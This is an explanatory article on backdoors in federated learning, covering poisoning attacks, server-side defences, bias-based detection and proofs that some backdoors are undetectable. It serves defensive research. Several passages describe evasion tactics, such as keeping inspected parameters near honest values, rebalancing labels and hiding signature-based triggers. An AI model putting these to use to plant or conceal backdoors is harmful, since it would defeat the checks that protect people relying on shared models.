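# Which parameters carry a backdoor, and when inspecting part of a model is enough to find the attacker

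## Backdoors in models trained by many clients

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a phrase or a style of writing, and then gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a certain sticker on it. Ordinary testing does not expose the fault because the test images don't contain the sticker.

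In federated learning, many clients (phones, hospitals, companies) train one shared model. Each client keeps its data private and sends a central server only the changes that its training made to the model. A malicious client can plant a backdoor through the changes it sends. The server cannot search the training data for triggers such as stickers, because it receives only a long list of numbers from each client. How much of each list the server must inspect to find the malicious clients depends on which parts of the network carry the backdoor.

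### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, set out as follows. The server holds the current model, w, which is simply the list of all its parameters. It picks some clients and sends them w. Client k starts from w, trains for a few passes over its own data and ends with slightly different parameters, wₖ. Its update is the difference:

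Δₖ = wₖ − w

The client returns Δₖ. The server averages the updates it has received and adds the average to the old model:

new w = w + η × (average of the Δₖ)

Here η is the server's learning rate, often set to 1. The original form of this procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), gives more weight to clients that report more data. A malicious client could exaggerate the size of its data set to gain weight, so many studies of attacks weight all clients equally instead (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *BackFed*).

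A neural network's parameters are weights and biases. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and then adds a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Software usually stores a layer's weights in one named block, called a parameter tensor, and its biases in another. Several papers call each tensor a "layer", so their counts of the layers that matter are counts of tensors. The last layer of a classifier has one output for each class, and so typically one bias for each class. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each update contained 536,768 weights and 842 biases, ten of them in the output layer.

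### Dogs, horses and a plus sign

An experiment by Ozdayi and colleagues shows how little an attacker has to do. Forty clients share the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures evenly, and four of the clients are malicious. Each malicious client draws a plus sign on half of its dog pictures and relabels them "horse". It then trains normally on all its pictures, altered and unaltered. Each attacker alters roughly 60 pictures, for a total of about 250.

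After 100 rounds of plain averaging, the shared model classified 88.6% of dog pictures with a plus sign as horses. A model trained without the attack made the same mistake on 6.6% of them, presumably because dogs and horses look somewhat alike in tiny photographs. Accuracy on clean pictures was 79.4% with the attack and 79.0% without it, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

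Relabelling training data is the simplest way to plant a backdoor. An attacker who controls a client's software can also manipulate the training or the finished update. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes attackers who multiply their update by a large factor so that it outweighs the honest ones, and others who constrain training so that the update stays close to what an honest client would send.

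In a distributed backdoor attack, the malicious clients divide the trigger among themselves. Each of the four attackers draws only one stroke of the plus sign on its dog pictures, and the attacker later presents the complete plus sign to the finished model. This is meant to make each malicious update deviate less from the honest ones. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, doubt that splitting the trigger achieves much by itself. Earlier comparisons had set several attackers with pieces against a single attacker with the whole trigger, so they changed both the number of attackers and the splitting. Lian and colleagues varied these separately in 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with equal tuning, changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending largely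 on where the pieces were in the image.

They also found that a single piece of the trigger tends to activate the backdoor by itself. In models trained on the pieces, the most effective piece worked at a median of 86% of the full trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. Each client in a split attack therefore seems to plant something close to a small backdoor of its own, which a server could look for in that client's update. The experiments cover only patch-like triggers in image classification.

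### How to score an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Test sets leave out inputs that already belong to the chosen class, because a model without a backdoor would usually give that output for them too. Ozdayi and colleagues, who call the measure backdoor accuracy, test only pictures of dogs, whereas Lian and colleagues test pictures from every class except the chosen one. Figures from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. Main-task accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger.

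A defence that rejects clients should also be judged by its false positive rate, the share of honest clients that the server wrongly flags as malicious. If the server in the dog-and-horse experiment rejected nine of the 36 honest clients, the rate would be 25%. A model can be accurate even when this rate is high, because the remaining clients may hold enough similar data to train it. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes some honest updates, but they judge it mainly by accuracy and attack success.

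The loss is more serious when clients hold different kinds of data, known as non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) data. Clients may differ in their mix of labels, the features of their examples or the number of examples they hold (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*). Experimenters often simulate these differences by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter α makes the mixes more lopsided. Dao and colleagues use α = 0.5. Non-IID data also makes detection harder, because an honest client with hundreds of images of horses and hardly any of dogs will push the model towards answering "horse", somewhat as an attacker would.

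### Defences that read the whole update

MultiKrum selects updates that are close to other updates. It builds on Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues designed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) to withstand clients that send arbitrary vectors. With n clients and at most f attackers, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates (34 if n is 40 and f is 4), and keeps only the update with the lowest score. MultiKrum instead averages several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly adapted version of this step.

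FLAME, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, compares directions. The cosine similarity of two updates a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If an attacker multiplies its update by ten, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold and the similarity stays as it was. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

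FLAME applies density-based clustering to the distances, which groups updates that lie in the same crowded region and treats isolated ones as outliers. This method does not need the number of groups in advance. An older algorithm, DBSCAN, uses one preset distance to decide which points are neighbours. FLAME uses its successor, HDBSCAN, which adapts that distance to each cluster. FLAME accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients and rejects all clients outside it, so it assumes that most clients are honest. It then shortens any accepted update that exceeds the median length (this is called clipping), averages the updates, and adds random Gaussian noise to the result to weaken whatever remains of the backdoor.

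With the robust learning rate of Ozdayi and colleagues, the server keeps every client's update. For each parameter, it counts how many updates would raise the value and how many would lower it. If the two counts differ by less than a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. The threshold in the dog-and-horse experiment was 8, so at least 24 of the 40 clients had to agree on a direction. Attack success fell from 88.6% to 9.0%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79.4% to 77.5%.

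### What it means for a parameter to carry the signal

A parameter can carry a backdoor in three senses. It may change a lot when a client trains on triggered examples. The backdoor may depend on the parameter, so that undoing the change weakens the backdoor. Or the parameter may differ between malicious and honest clients reliably enough for a server to tell them apart.

A parameter can have one of these properties without the others. Weights that respond to fur might change greatly in all forty updates, since every client trains on pictures of animals, and they would then be useless for detection. The output bias for "horse" might rise in the attackers' updates because the attackers have more pictures with that label. This would reveal the attackers even if the backdoor worked just as well with the bias reset to its previous value. A weight that the backdoor cannot work without might hardly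 change.

Showing how much a parameter changed takes different evidence from showing that the backdoor depends on it. To measure the change, it is enough to compare parameters before and after training, ideally alongside a copy of the same client trained on clean data. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) analyzes malicious clients' models and concludes that anomalies are more likely in the biases of the final layer. That finding does not establish whether the backdoor depends on those biases.

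Testing whether a backdoor depends on certain parameters requires replacing them with clean values and measuring attack success again. Researchers identify backdoor-critical layers this way. For a related purpose, Ozdayi and colleagues instead ranked parameters by an estimate of how strongly the model's answers on triggered pictures respond to each one (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix) and followed the top 100 through training. Such a ranking suggests which parameters the backdoor depends on but doesn't test that dependence.

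Showing that a detector separates attackers from honest clients requires testing it on many clients whose roles are known, including under non-IID data, and counting the attackers it misses and the honest clients it flags. A visible difference between one attacker and one honest client is a reason to run this test, but not a substitute for it. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) aims to separate the two groups by looking for outliers among fragments of the updates, such as the kernels (small filters) of an image-processing network.

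### Reasons to inspect only part of an update

Partial inspection means judging a client from a chosen subset of the parameters in its update. One advantage is that it saves computation. MultiKrum compares every pair of clients across all parameters, so its computation grows in proportion to the size of the model and the square of the number of clients. The robust learning rate reads each update once, and a check of the output biases reads only those biases. With forty clients and the network of Wilkerson and colleagues, MultiKrum computes about 420 million squared differences per round, while the bias check reads 400 numbers. Even 420 million squared differences take little computation compared with training, so the saving should matter most with large models and many clients.

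Wilkerson and colleagues' other reason for inspecting only part of an update is privacy. Updates can leak information about the data used to compute them, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list such leakage among the main threats to federated learning. Inspecting less of an update protects privacy only if the server can't read the rest, so the server must not receive the full update in readable form. Clients could send the rest under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update of all clients. Lian and colleagues note that secure aggregation removes the signal that most server-side filters use, so the protocol would have to leave a small part of each update readable. It would also need a way to exclude flagged clients from the combined update.

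A smaller set of parameters may also contain less noise. Suppose that each of d parameters varies independently among clients with variance σ². The expected squared distance between two honest updates is then 2dσ², which grows with d. The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove for Krum has the same difficulty, because it holds only if √d × σ, times a factor that depends on n and f, is smaller than the length of the true gradient, the direction in which honest training would move the model.

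Suppose an attacker shifts its update by a total length δ, confined to the ten output biases. This adds δ² to the expected squared distance from an honest client. If the variation is normally distributed, the squared distance over all 537,610 parameters fluctuates by about 2,070σ² from pair to pair, and over the ten biases alone by about 9σ². A shift of δ² = 50σ² would therefore be noticeable when comparing only the biases, but not when comparing all the parameters. Real updates are neither independent nor normal across parameters, so the numbers are only an illustration. They also assume that the server has picked the right ten parameters, since comparing only those ten would miss a shift elsewhere in the network.

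## Why a few parameters could distinguish an attacker

A server that inspects only ten parameters needs a reason to choose those ten. The reason to choose a classifier's output biases is that, under the usual training method, the change in each class's bias depends on how many of the client's examples have that label, and an attacker who relabels dogs as horses changes those counts.

### How labels move the output biases

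The last layer of a classifier turns the signals z from the previous layer into a score q for each class c:

q_c = w_c · z + b_c

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(q_c) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with label y is

L = −log p_y = −q_y + log Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

Raising the bias b_c raises q_c by the same amount. The logarithm of the sum then grows at the rate p_c. The term −q_y falls at the rate 1 if c is the example's label and otherwise stays the same. The gradient of the loss with respect to b_c is therefore p_c − 1 for the labelled class and p_c for every other class. Averaging over the client's examples gives

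gradient for b_c = (mean predicted probability of c) − (share of examples labelled c)

Gradient descent moves a parameter against its gradient, so a bias rises when its class is more common among the labels than the model predicts. The gradients of all the biases add up to zero. Chen and Vikalo (2023) point out in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* that, on a single example, the labelled class's bias moves one way by as much as all the others together move the other way. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023) derive a gradient of zero for the other biases in *FedGrad*. This is a slip, since softmax can't raise one probability without lowering the rest.

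Now take a client with 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and a model that has learned nothing yet and gives every class a probability of 0.1. If the client is honest, all ten gradients are zero. If it relabels 50 of its 100 dogs as horses, dogs make up 5% of the labels and horses 15%:

dog: 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05

horse: 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05

With a learning rate of η, one step over all the pictures lowers the dog bias by 0.05η and raises the horse bias by the same amount. Each attacker in Ozdayi and colleagues' experiment was in a similar position, with about 60 relabelled dogs among its 1,250 pictures.

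Whether a server would detect the attacker's shift depends on how much honest clients differ. If each client's 1,000 pictures are a random sample from one balanced pool, the share of any class has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. The attacker's shift is then about five standard deviations, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If the server already had reason to check this pair of classes, it could subtract the dog gradient from the horse gradient and find a shift of seven standard deviations.

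Clients with non-IID data are much harder to judge. If honest clients' class shares vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift is only half a standard deviation, and many honest clients have more horses than the attacker claims. That much variation is not extreme. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) describes the Dirichlet distribution as the most common choice in experiments. With ten classes, this distribution gives a standard deviation of 0.1 at α = 0.8 and 0.12 at α = 0.5.

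### The same biases later in training

Uniform predictions are realistic only at the start. Chen and Vikalo derive the expected change in an output bias over R passes through a client's data:

expected change in b_c = ηR (D_c × Σⱼ Eⱼ − E_c)

D_c is the share of the client's examples labelled c, and E_c is the average probability that the model gives to c on examples with other labels. In an untrained model with ten classes, every E is 0.1 and their sum is 1, so one pass gives η(D_c − 0.1), as in the example above. As the model improves, the E values shrink, so differences in class mix change the biases less. A client whose examples are mostly horses sends a small bias update if the model already recognises them.

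Suppose every E has fallen to 0.02. Class shares that vary by 0.1 now make honest gradients vary by only 0.02. The relabelled dogs still shift the horse gradient by about 0.05 on the first step, because they are labelled "horse" while the model still predicts "dog". That shift has grown from 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations of the honest gradients. If the shared model learns the backdoor, it predicts "horse" for dogs with a plus sign, which matches the attackers' labels, so the shift fades. The output biases should therefore expose this attack best in the rounds when the model classifies well but has not yet learned the backdoor.

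These calculations assume plain gradient descent. Chen and Vikalo note that optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's steps by its past gradients, so the updates are no longer proportional to the gradient. In their experiments, the output biases still separated balanced from unbalanced clients, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### Labels, not triggers

The bias gradient measures how far the label frequencies differ from the model's predictions, so an attack shows up in it only if it changes that difference. The gradient has no term for the plus sign. In an untrained model, a client whose annotator mistook 50 dogs for horses would therefore send the same bias update as the attacker.

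An attacker can keep the label proportions unchanged. Suppose the malicious client also removes 50 genuine horses and adds 50 ordinary dogs. Each class again makes up 10% of its labels, and with uniform predictions all ten gradients are exactly zero. A trained model would still expose this client, because it would predict "horse" for about 5% of the pictures, while 10% are labelled "horse". To avoid this mismatch too, the attacker could draw the plus sign only on genuine horses and leave every label correct. Labels and predictions would then agree as they do for an honest client. The backdoor would probably be harder to plant, because the model can already recognise those pictures without the plus sign.

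The final layer's weights carry more information than its biases. For the weight that connects signal l to class c, the gradient on one example is the bias gradient multiplied by z_l, the strength of that signal. If some signals from the earlier layers respond to the plus sign, the weights from those signals to "horse" change more in the attacker's update than relabelling alone would explain. *FedGrad* relies on attackers having similar updates in this layer, since they share a goal and usually poison much of their data.

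The link between labels and biases also weakens one of the reasons for partial inspection. Reading fewer parameters is supposed to protect clients' privacy, but the output biases are among the most revealing parameters in an update. *Federated Mixture of Experts* (2021) shows with a short calculation that if a client takes a single step from a randomly initialised model, the server can easily work out the client's mix of labels from the updated biases. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) relates the expected bias update over a full local pass to the client's class proportions. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes an attack that infers the label mix in graph neural networks from last-layer gradients, using similar data held by the server. Chen and Vikalo use the same leak to choose clients with balanced data so that training converges faster. If the clients are hospitals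 and the classes are diagnoses, a server that reads ten biases may learn how common each diagnosis is at each hospital.

### Dilution by irrelevant parameters

The case for inspecting few parameters doesn't depend on output biases in particular. It applies wherever an attacker's deviation is concentrated. If each of d parameters varies independently and normally with variance σ², as in the earlier illustration, the squared distance between two honest updates has a standard deviation of 2σ²√(2d). An attacker who shifts k of the parameters by an amount a each adds ka² to its expected squared distance from an honest client. Measured in standard deviations, it stands out by

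ka² / (2σ²√(2d))

If the server compares only the k shifted parameters, k replaces d under the square root, so the separation grows by a factor of √(d/k).

In the network of Wilkerson and colleagues, d is 537,610. If the attacker shifts each of the ten output biases by a = 2σ, it stands out by 0.02 standard deviations over the whole update and by 4.5 over the ten biases. To reach 4.5 over the whole update, it would have to shift each bias by about 30σ. The server could instead measure each update's distance from the average of many honest updates, which removes the noise of the second client. This doubles both figures, but the attacker still stands out by only about 0.04 standard deviations over the whole update.

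The benefit falls quickly if the subset is too broad. Reading all 842 biases in the network instead of the ten in the output layer lowers the separation from 4.5 to about 0.5. An attacker who knows which parameters the server reads can aim for a separation of zero by keeping those parameters close to their honest values, if the backdoor works without shifting them.

Unlike in the model, the noise in real updates is not independent across parameters. For example, the ten output-bias gradients always add up to zero. Correlation generally makes the full squared distance fluctuate more than the formula predicts. If honest parameters moved in lockstep in groups of 100, the fluctuation would be ten times larger, and the attacker would be even harder to find in the whole update. The server could correct for known correlations, but it would need to estimate them from far fewer clients than there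 are parameters. Noise also differs from layer to layer, so a very variable layer can dominate the distance even if it has few parameters.

The calculation also assumes that the defender already knows which parameters to inspect. *FedGrad* justifies inspecting the last layer partly by citing a claim from earlier work that only a tiny portion of an update matters much to the backdoor. But the parameters the backdoor needs may not be the ones that distinguish attackers from honest clients.

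### The price of searching

When the backdoor's location is unknown, a server could test every parameter tensor separately. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, usually has 62. If each test wrongly flags an honest client 1% of the time and the tests are independent, an honest client passes all of them with probability 0.99⁶², or about 0.54. A server that rejects any client flagged by at least one test would therefore reject about 46% of honest clients, or about 17 of the 36 in Ozdayi and colleagues' experiment.

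Real tests on one update are not independent. If all 62 always agreed, the false positive rate would stay at 1%, and it can't exceed 62% however the tests depend on each other. A server that tests only the tensor in which a client looks most unusual faces the same rate, because it searched all the tensors to choose that one. The rules for choosing layers, described in a later section, have to be judged with this in mind.

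The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1% or below, each test may flag an honest client only 0.016% of the time, or once in 6,200. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to 3.6. The server then catches fewer attackers:

| Attacker's shift in one tensor | Caught by one test of the right tensor | Caught by that test when the server corrects for 62 |
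|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 75% | 27% |
| 4.5 standard deviations | 98% | 82% |

Searching is still much better than comparing whole updates if the deviation is in one small tensor. With a separation of 0.02, a test of the whole update would catch the attacker hardly more often than it flags an honest client. The threshold for a search also rises slowly with the number of tests. Testing all 537,610 parameters in Wilkerson and colleagues' network one by one would raise it only to about 5.5 standard deviations. But that search would usually miss an attacker who shifts ten biases by two standard deviations each, because the shift stands out only when the server tests them together.

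The stricter threshold is also hard to set. The server has to estimate how extreme the most unusual of 6,200 honest updates would be from the few dozen it sees in a forty-client round. Under non-IID data, a few honest clients may be far more extreme than they would be under a normal distribution.

The server could instead reject a client only when the same tensor raises an alarm in two rounds. This would lower the false positive rate over 62 tensors to 0.6% if the rounds were independent, but they aren't, because an honest client with an unusual data set is unusual in every round. The client with hundreds of horses and hardly any dogs would raise the alarm on the output biases both times.

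### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Choosing the right parameters helps only if the backdoor leaves a detectable trace somewhere. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors leave none. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

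One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a circuit to the network that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. An inspector who only submits inputs and observes outputs can't feasibly produce a valid signature, so never sees the override. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. The construction doesn't protect the company from an inspector who reads the weights, because the checking circuit may be visible there. A federated server can read the weights, and it also fixes the network's structure, so a client can't simply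 attach a circuit.

Their stronger result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and all the training data. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Each hidden unit has its own g, a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and its own random b. Training changes only the output weights. The malicious company instead draws each g from a distribution that makes g · v always very close to a whole number plus one half, where v is the secret key. Adding v to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. This changes the sign of every cosine, which flips the classifier's answer unless the original input was very close to the decision boundary.

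To detect the backdoor, the inspector would have to distinguish these draws from ordinary normally distributed ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an efficient method for this would also solve certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction uses a network of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The network's first-layer weights vary slightly more along one secret direction. An inspector with full access can't efficiently detect this backdoor if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find a modest group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

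These full-access results also cover partial inspection. An inspector with all the weights could choose to look at only some of them, so if no efficient test of the whole model works, no efficient test of a part does either. In the Fourier construction, the backdoor works through the entire first layer, yet no efficient test of that layer or the rest of the network can reveal that the company planted it.

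*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, presenting a construction that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs. It also describes earlier work that uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does, to extend full-access undetectability to a class of neural networks and to language models. The paper calls those earlier constructions far from practical.

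These results do not establish whether a server can detect ordinary poisoned training. In the Fourier and ReLU constructions, the attacker chooses random first-layer weights that training does not change. In federated learning, the server supplies the starting model and every client trains from it. The server can also compare each client's update with the others from the same round, whereas the bank receives a single finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their full-access result a proof of concept because developers normally keep training a network after initializing it randomly, and they leave open whether the hidden backdoors would survive that training. They also suspect that strategies based on poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable", since existing defences find statistical traces of them.

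*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who poisons only labels can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. The attacker relies on ordinary training to teach the model which inputs count as triggers, so the defender can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both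 the backdoored models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

The theorem concerns recovering the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a malicious client. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a federated server usually lacks. The theorem does not cover a malicious client that edits its update directly instead of only relabelling its data.

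## How many weights change, and how many are enough

*FedGrad* repeats a claim from earlier work that only a tiny portion of an update matters to a backdoor. This could mean that training on poisoned data changes few parameters, which is false in the networks where researchers have counted them. Or it could mean that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing few parameters, which several experiments confirm. To find attackers, a server also needs to know whether the changed parameters are unusual compared with those of honest clients.

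### What counts as a change

A count of changed parameters needs a threshold, because a parameter that moves by a billionth has technically changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define the sparsity of an update as

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed parameters) / (number of parameters)

and ignore differences of up to 10⁻⁵. Their work concerns ordinary language models, not backdoors. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

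The result can depend on the tolerance within which two parameter values count as equal. In one experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run but froze every parameter that the first run had left unchanged. The two finished models agreed in 94.0% of their parameters at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and in all of them at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

A fixed tolerance also treats large and small weights differently. Many language models store their weights as bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the values themselves. The gap is about 0.008 just above 1 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. A weight near 0.001 can therefore move to the next available value without exceeding a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a relative threshold instead, and count a weight as changed if

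|new − old| > 10⁻³ × max(|new|, |old|)

This measure counts any difference between two bfloat16 numbers as a change. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. Even these figures partly reflect the number format, since rounding erases a change much smaller than the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

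Counting changed layers instead of changed parameters can overstate or understate how much of a network changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar, small share of nearly every weight matrix, so a count of layers would suggest that almost the whole network had changed. A count of one tensor out of 62 in ResNet-18 can understate the change, because that tensor could be the ten output biases or a block of 2.4 million weights, about a fifth of the total.

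The count also needs a baseline, because training without an attack changes parameters too. A fair baseline is a clean copy of the same client that starts from the same model and trains for the same number of steps. Two clean copies will also differ if they train on their examples in a different order. An experimenter could set the threshold so that two clean copies differ in only 1% of parameters, about 5,400 in the network of Wilkerson and colleagues, and then count how many more differ between a poisoned copy and a clean one.

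Clean controls are necessary even for a measure as simple as the length of the update. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares backdoored language models with clean ones, at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. Update length separated the two groups much less well than other measures.

### Direct counts

No count with a matched clean reference appears to exist for federated clients. The closest figures come from Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, who trained three models centrally and counted every parameter that differed at all before and after training:

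| Model | Changed by clean training | Changed by poisoned training | Attack success after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 90.26% | 91.33% | 99.82% |
| ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.00% | >99.99% | 94.58% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model, for news topics | >99.99% | 99.84% | 100.00% |

Poisoned training left only 20 of ResNet-18's 11,183,582 parameters unchanged, and all the backdoors worked.

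Clean training of the two image networks began at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, whereas poisoned training began from the finished clean networks. The figures therefore show that ordinary poisoned training can change most of a network's parameters, but not how much of the change was due to the backdoor. A federated client trains for fewer steps, but the share of parameters changed would probably still be high, because a single step changes every parameter whose gradient isn't zero.

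Gradient descent tends to spread a backdoor over many weights because it changes each weight in proportion to the signal that weight multiplies. Suppose 100 signals entering the output layer each respond to the trigger with strength 1, and the backdoor needs to raise the "horse" score by 5. Training then raises all 100 weights equally, by 0.05 each, and the total length of the change is 0.05 × √100, or 0.5. Raising a single weight by 5 would have the same effect on the score, but the change would be ten times as long. In general, k weights each need to move by 5/k, and the length is 5/√k. Spreading a backdoor over many weights therefore makes both the total change and the change to each weight smaller, so the backdoor is harder to distinguish from the ordinary variation among honest clients.

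Legitimate training can also hide the weight changes that a backdoor causes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors in the weight differences of language models, and in its experiments the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training data. According to the paper, if that share were smaller, the largest directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The paper did not test how quickly its methods degrade as the share falls.

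### Malicious and honest updates side by side

An older study, *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, compares the size of the changes in federated updates. Ten clients with non-IID data train a small network on CIFAR-10, and the attackers relabel pictures of cars with a stripe as "bird". In every round, the study records the largest change each client made to any weight, relative to the shared model.

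With one attacker, a third of whose data was poisoned, only the attacker's final-layer biases looked abnormal. The largest change in these biases was clearly greater than in the honest clients' at first, but the gap closed by about round 7. The shared model barely learned the backdoor, so a server that flagged the attacker would have detected an attack that was failing anyway.

With two attackers sharing the same amount of poisoned data, the backdoor worked better and the gap closed sooner, by about round 5. With five attackers, no gap was visible in any round, and the shared model learned the backdoor better than the main task. The study's explanation is that five attackers out of ten are no longer a minority, so they no longer look like outliers. Each attacker also poisoned less of its data, which may have contributed. If two attackers had each poisoned a sixth of their data, five would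 each have poisoned about a fifteenth. In tests with a single attacker, poisoning a tenth of its data still made it stand out until about round 6, but poisoning a fiftieth produced a much smaller deviation.

A more effective attack was not always less visible. At a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, a single attacker planted the backdoor successfully but still stood out in most rounds. The attacker's deviation rose and fell sharply, apparently because honest updates kept weakening the backdoor and the attacker kept restoring it.

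The early fading at the lower learning rate is hard to reconcile with the softmax calculation above, which implies that the biases keep shifting until the shared model has learned the backdoor. But that calculation covers only the first step of local training. The attacker in this study makes two passes over data that contain many copies of the same striped cars. Once the earlier layers produce useful signals, the attacker's local model may learn those copies within a few steps, after which the biases would change little.

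The study records only the largest change, so it would miss a thousand small shifts in a middle layer even if the backdoor depended on all of them. It shows where one large change appeared, but it doesn't show that the other parameters stayed the same. It also gives no false positive rate, because it compares curves and does not test a rule for rejecting clients.

### Ranking parameters by Fisher information

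Ozdayi and colleagues approached the question through sensitivity rather than size of change. The diagonal Fisher information of parameter wᵢ is

Fᵢ = average over examples of (∂ log p_y / ∂wᵢ)²

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the label y. A large value means that a small change in wᵢ would noticeably alter that probability. For the output bias of "horse", on an example labelled "horse", the derivative is 1 − p_horse. A dog with a plus sign and the label "horse" therefore contributes 0.64 if the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.2, but only 0.01 once the probability reaches 0.9.

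The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 1.4 trillion entries for this experiment's network of 1.2 million parameters. Its diagonal has one entry per parameter and leaves out how parameters act together. The standard definition averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Ozdayi and colleagues instead used labels they supplied, which gives the empirical Fisher information.

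After each round, they computed the diagonal twice on the same triggered pictures, first with the attackers' label and then with the true one. They kept the 100 highest-ranked parameters (0.008% of the network) from each calculation and tracked whether the server's changes to these parameters favoured the attackers or the honest clients. The experiment used pictures of clothing, in which the attackers labelled sandals with a plus sign as "sneakers", and handwritten digits, in which they labelled 1s with a plus sign as 7s.

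Under plain averaging, the balance soon shifted towards the attackers and the shared model learned the backdoor. With the robust learning rate, the balance continued to favour the honest clients and the backdoor failed. Ozdayi and colleagues describe this balance as loosely linked to the backdoor's loss.

The experiment helps explain why their defence works, but it does not measure how concentrated a backdoor is. They chose the number 100 in advance, so they would have followed 100 parameters whether the backdoor depended on 50 or 500,000. The top 100 parameters' share of the total Fisher information would be a better measure of concentration. The ranking for honest clients also uses triggered pictures, so it identifies the parameters that matter for resisting the backdoor, which may differ from those that matter on ordinary pictures.

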